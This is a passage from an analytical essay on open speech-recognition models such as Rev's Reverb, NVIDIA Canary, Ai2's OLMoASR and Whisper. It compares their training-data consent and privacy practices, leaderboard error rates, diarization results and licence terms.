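NVIDIA also published much of the training data. Cohen's *Now We're Talking* announced the Granary dataset, which has nearly 650,000 hours for speech recognition and over 350,000 for translation. It draws on older public collections that include YouTube videos and European Parliament sessions. NVIDIA added 227,000 human-labelled hours from an in-house set to these collections. That is more than Rev's 200,000 hours, but it covers 25 languages and includes translation, so it probably contains much less transcribed English.

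NVIDIA's answers to its own privacy questions are less convincing. It answers "None" when asked whether it used personal data to create the model. This is hard to accept, because a recording of a named politician is personal data under EU law, even if the speech was public. NVIDIA also says that correcting or removing data on request is "not possible with externally-sourced data." It does name the collections, so speakers can find out where to look.

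### Public data without the speakers' consent

Ai2 disclosed more than NVIDIA about how it made its model. It gathered 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the public internet, then filtered them down to about 1 million hours. It released the code for filtering, training and testing. Ai2's *OLMoASR* page lists the weights under Apache 2.0.

This openness lets other researchers check which choices mattered. Ngo and colleagues found that many transcripts repeated the same line, often because a machine had written them. Removing these transcripts discarded about 40% of the hours but reduced a small model's average WER from 37.2% to 22.7%. Outsiders could repeat that experiment with Ai2's data and code, but would need Rev's help to run a similar one on Rev's corpus.

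Ai2 describes the training data as fully open, but it released identifiers rather than audio. Researchers use the identifiers to download each recording from its original source. Uploaders therefore keep some control, because new researchers can't get a recording that way once it has been taken down. Removals also make Ai2's work harder to repeat, and they don't change the models Ai2 has already trained.

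Ai2 licenses the filtered *OLMoASR-Mix* dataset under ODC-BY, an open data licence, but the dataset's page says it is intended for research and education. Ngo and colleagues strongly recommend using the data only for academic research, and advise against using it in deployed systems without first investigating the legal, privacy and fairness risks. Yet a company can deploy the finished models under Apache 2.0. The warning is sensible, but a small company is unlikely to be able to investigate a million hours of other people's recordings.

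Carnegie Mellon researchers avoided some of this uncertainty by building OWSM (Open Whisper-style Speech Model) from existing speech collections. In *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023), they promised to release their data preparation and training scripts, model weights and training logs. Later versions of OWSM used about 180,000 hours of speech. *OWLS* (2025), which presents larger models trained on the same data, describes the collections as publicly accessible but not all open source, because some have licence restrictions. It also reports adding 180,000 hours from YouTube.

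For people who need fewer restrictions, *OWSM v3.1* (2024) describes a smaller model trained only on collections with permissive terms, and lists the licence for each, as a cautious start-up would need. But the researchers had to leave out more than half of their data, and almost all the remaining English was people reading aloud. The exception was AMI, a set of recorded meetings, and the version NVIDIA used has only about 70 hours. Rev's corpus has far more of the unscripted conversation that a model needs to transcribe interviews and meetings well.

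### Speech that people donated

One of the permissive collections was Common Voice, which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, set up so that people could donate their speech. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences and check one another's recordings. *OWSM v3.1* lists Common Voice under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright so that anyone can use a work for any purpose, including commercially. Volunteers know before they record that strangers will be able to use their voices, so they have a choice that the nurse in the earlier example never had.

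Volunteers who contribute recordings to Common Voice can't easily withdraw them. NVIDIA trained Canary-1b-v2 partly on version 7.0 of the dataset, which dates from 2021. If a volunteer had asked Mozilla in 2023 to delete her recordings, NVIDIA's copy could still have contained them two years later. Volunteers may also not have imagined every use that CC0 allows, such as training a model to imitate voices.

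Speech data recorded with consent can still carry limits on its use. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) contains simulated conversations between speakers with African accents, including some between doctors and patients. Each conversation began with the speakers giving their consent, and the researchers removed identifying information from that part of the recording. They paid contributors $10 to $20 an hour and published the recordings under a non-commercial licence.

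| Collection | Can outsiders get the audio? | Did the speakers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Yes | Yes, they donated it |
| Afrispeech-Dialog | Yes, for non-commercial use | Yes, at the start of each recording |
| OLMoASR's data | Yes, while it stays online | Ai2 does not report asking them |
| Whisper's data | No | OpenAI does not report asking them |
| Reverb's data | No | Unknown |

A developer that publishes all its data can therefore have less basis for saying the speakers consented than a company that keeps its data private. Rev, for example, could in principle have asked every speaker for permission, though there is no evidence that it did.

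### Does Rev's corpus still give it an advantage?

Rev's corpus seems to give Rev a small lead over free models on long recordings but none on short ones. The best evidence is the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in a version updated to 27 March 2026, gives the following average word error rates (WERs).

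| System | Public weights? | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| RevAI Fusion | No | 7.12 | 9.54 |
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 5.42 | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32 | 10.7 |
| NVIDIA Canary-1b-v2 | Yes | 7.15 | not listed |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 7.44 | 11.2 |

RevAI Fusion is a paid service, so its scores do not measure how well the Reverb weights would perform. If Rev trained Fusion on much the same library, the scores are still a reasonable guide to how much that library helps. On long recordings, Fusion beats Cohere's free model by only 0.19 points and trails ElevenLabs, which does not have Rev's library, by more than two points. On short clips, Cohere's model is well ahead of Fusion.

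The long-form results may also slightly favour Rev. Rev's own service made the reference transcripts for two of the four long-form test sets, the earnings calls. The leaderboard's scoring ignores filler words such as "um", but its published description does not mention ignoring repeated words, so a model may still lose points for leaving out repetitions that are in the reference transcript.

Leaderboard scores from different dates are not comparable. For an earlier version of the leaderboard, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* post reported a long-form WER of 6.43 for Whisper large-v3, and The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* reported 5.04 for Fusion. By March 2026, both figures had risen by more than four points. Whisper's weights had not changed, so the tests or the scoring must have changed. Fusion made about 22% fewer errors than Whisper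 in the earlier version and 15% fewer in the later one.

Test set-up matters as much for Rev's original comparison. Rev scored Whisper large-v3 at 13.67 and 18.53 on the two sets of earnings calls, while Ngo and colleagues, using OpenAI's evaluation method, got 9.4 and 12.8 for the same model. Their scores are slightly better than Rev's for its own research model, but worse than those for its production pipeline. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the original Whisper paper, reported 9.7 and 12.6 for an earlier version, so the lower figures are not an outlier.

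This does not prove that Whisper is better than Reverb. Ngo and colleagues decoded the audio more elaborately than Rev did. OpenAI's scoring method also ignores filler words, which Rev's verbatim references include, so Reverb's score might improve under that method too. A fair comparison would run both models with their best settings and score them the same way, but none of these studies did so.

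Sanni and colleagues independently tested Rev's larger diarization model on 30 of their recordings. They measured diarization error rate, the share of time in which a system misses a speaker or names the wrong one.

| Diarization model | All 30 recordings | 21 general conversations | 9 medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Titanet-L | 16.27% | 12.28% | 34.64% |
| pyannote | 21.30% | 19.09% | 31.46% |
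| Reverb diarization v2 | 26.87% | 20.10% | 58.04% |

Rev's model came last, even though Rev had fine-tuned it on 26,000 hours of conversation. It was only slightly worse than pyannote on general conversations, so most of the difference came from nine medical recordings, too few to support a firm conclusion. The test also allowed no margin for timing errors around changes of speaker, and the medical conversations averaged about 79 turns in six minutes. Rev's own tests counted words credited to the wrong speaker, so small timing errors mattered less. Still, a hospital should try the model on its own recordings before relying on Rev's figures.

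### Size, quality and style

Public corpora are now much larger than Rev's. *YODAS v3* (2026) describes one with more than a million hours of speech in many languages. Its developers used generative AI to help write the collection code, which suggests that such corpora will become easier to make.

Extra hours of data may not help much, though. Ngo and colleagues trained a small model on between 50,000 and 1 million hours of their filtered data, keeping total training the same. Using 20 times as many hours lowered the average WER by 2.1 points on short clips and 0.6 on long recordings. A larger model might have gained more. But their success in removing bad transcripts suggests that data quality matters more than quantity, which favours a corpus transcribed by people.

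Rev's data was especially useful for controlling how closely a transcript follows the speaker's words. This is difficult without clear labels, as Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) show in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*. They trained copies of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and edited transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the examples were verbatim, the model sometimes wrote down hesitations and sometimes left them out, and the user could not choose which. Rev's corpus is 60% verbatim, so a model trained on it would probably have had the same problem if Rev had not labelled the two styles.

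Wagner and colleagues solved this by adding tags that specify which style to use. In one experiment, they trained only the tags, using English examples, and the model's score for detecting hesitations and repetitions in German rose from 10% to 79%. Whisper had evidently already learned both styles, and the tags only had to select one. Developers may therefore be able to copy Reverb's most distinctive feature with a much smaller corpus than Rev's.

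Their work gives another reason to be careful with small differences on the leaderboard. They estimate that about 60% of Whisper's reported errors on AMI, one of the leaderboard's short-form test sets, were differences in style, not lost content. On recordings of TED talks, Whisper's WER was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference transcript, although it missed the same share of content words each time.

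Rev's corpus is probably still valuable for verbatim English transcription and for long conversations where people interrupt each other. But training on it no longer guarantees the most accurate general transcription model, even among models that anyone can use commercially.

### Do licence terms affect use?

People have built on Whisper far more than on Reverb, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the licence. Srivastav and colleagues report that about 32% of the open models on the leaderboard use Whisper's encoder or design, counting OpenAI's own versions. Ngo and colleagues counted at least 17 million downloads of official Whisper models from Hugging Face by August 2025. NVIDIA's page for Canary-1b-v2 showed 41,695 downloads in one month in 2026.

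*Comparing Speech-to-text Models*, by Brown University's computing centre, CCV, describes the options in the university's transcription service for staff and students. The service offers Whisper and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR on systems the university manages, along with Google's Gemini. The comparison also includes Cohere Transcribe but doesn't mention Reverb, although Reverb's licence allows research. A Hugging Face user asked for Reverb to be added to the leaderboard (xumo, in *Add model Revai/reverb-asr*), apparently without getting a reply.

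The licence could explain Brown's choice, because a university service may also transcribe lectures, administrative meetings and work for companies. But Reverb handles only English, while Brown's page compares support for 16 languages. Whisper also came out two years earlier, from a much better-known company, and had many more tools and guides by the time Rev released Reverb.

Wagner and colleagues' choice of model is also weak evidence that Reverb's licence deters companies. They work for a company, nyra labs, and built on Whisper even though they wanted to control transcription style, which Reverb already did. A company might well avoid a model whose derivatives it could not sell, but they also needed German, and they do not mention Reverb's licence as a reason.

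Even NVIDIA's change of licence doesn't isolate the effect of licensing. Canary-1b-v2 has more permissive terms than the first Canary, but it also supports 25 languages instead of four and was trained on different data. A better test would compare a model's downloads and derivatives before and after its developer changed only the licence with those of similar models. Downloads would still be a rough measure of use, because one company may download a file hundreds of times for automated testing while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

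No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the licence in this way. The licence probably has some effect, since some businesses cannot use Reverb without paying and others would not want to work out whether they can. But Reverb might have remained a minor model even under Apache 2.0.

### Is a non-commercial release worth having?

The best argument for Rev's licence is that researchers might otherwise have got nothing. Rev sells transcription and keeps Fusion closed, so it had little reason to give competitors a free model. Because Rev published the weights, Sanni and colleagues could find a weakness in Rev's diarization that the company's own tests had not shown. People can also examine how Reverb handles style, even if they later build something similar on another model.

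Non-commercial terms can also make tests more reliable, which permissive terms would not. Each track of the leaderboard includes at least one test set with a non-commercial licence, partly because commercial developers are less likely to have trained on it. This works only if developers respect the licence.

The main objection is that work on a restricted model helps fewer people. Suppose a university team spends a year adapting Reverb to recognize speech from people who stutter. A charity that wants to use the result in a free public service would probably need Rev's permission, and the team might not realize this until the charity got in touch. If the team had started with Whisper, the charity could use the model and a company could turn it into a product without asking anyone.

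This objection has become stronger since 2024, when Rev could offer researchers an unusual model trained entirely on human transcripts, with adjustable style. Now a team can start with a more accurate model from Cohere under Apache 2.0, although it must first request access. Cohere can still sell a service that runs the model for customers. In July 2026, it released an Arabic version on the same terms, which other developers can also adapt.

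For most new projects, a permissively licensed model is the better starting point. Reverb remains useful for studying verbatim transcription, and for teams that are sure they will never want a business to use their work. Rev could remove much of the objection to Reverb by relaxing the licence on its 2024 weights while keeping newer models closed. But developers don't always relax the licences on their older models. NVIDIA gave Canary-1b-v2 a permissive licence but left the first Canary under non-commercial terms.
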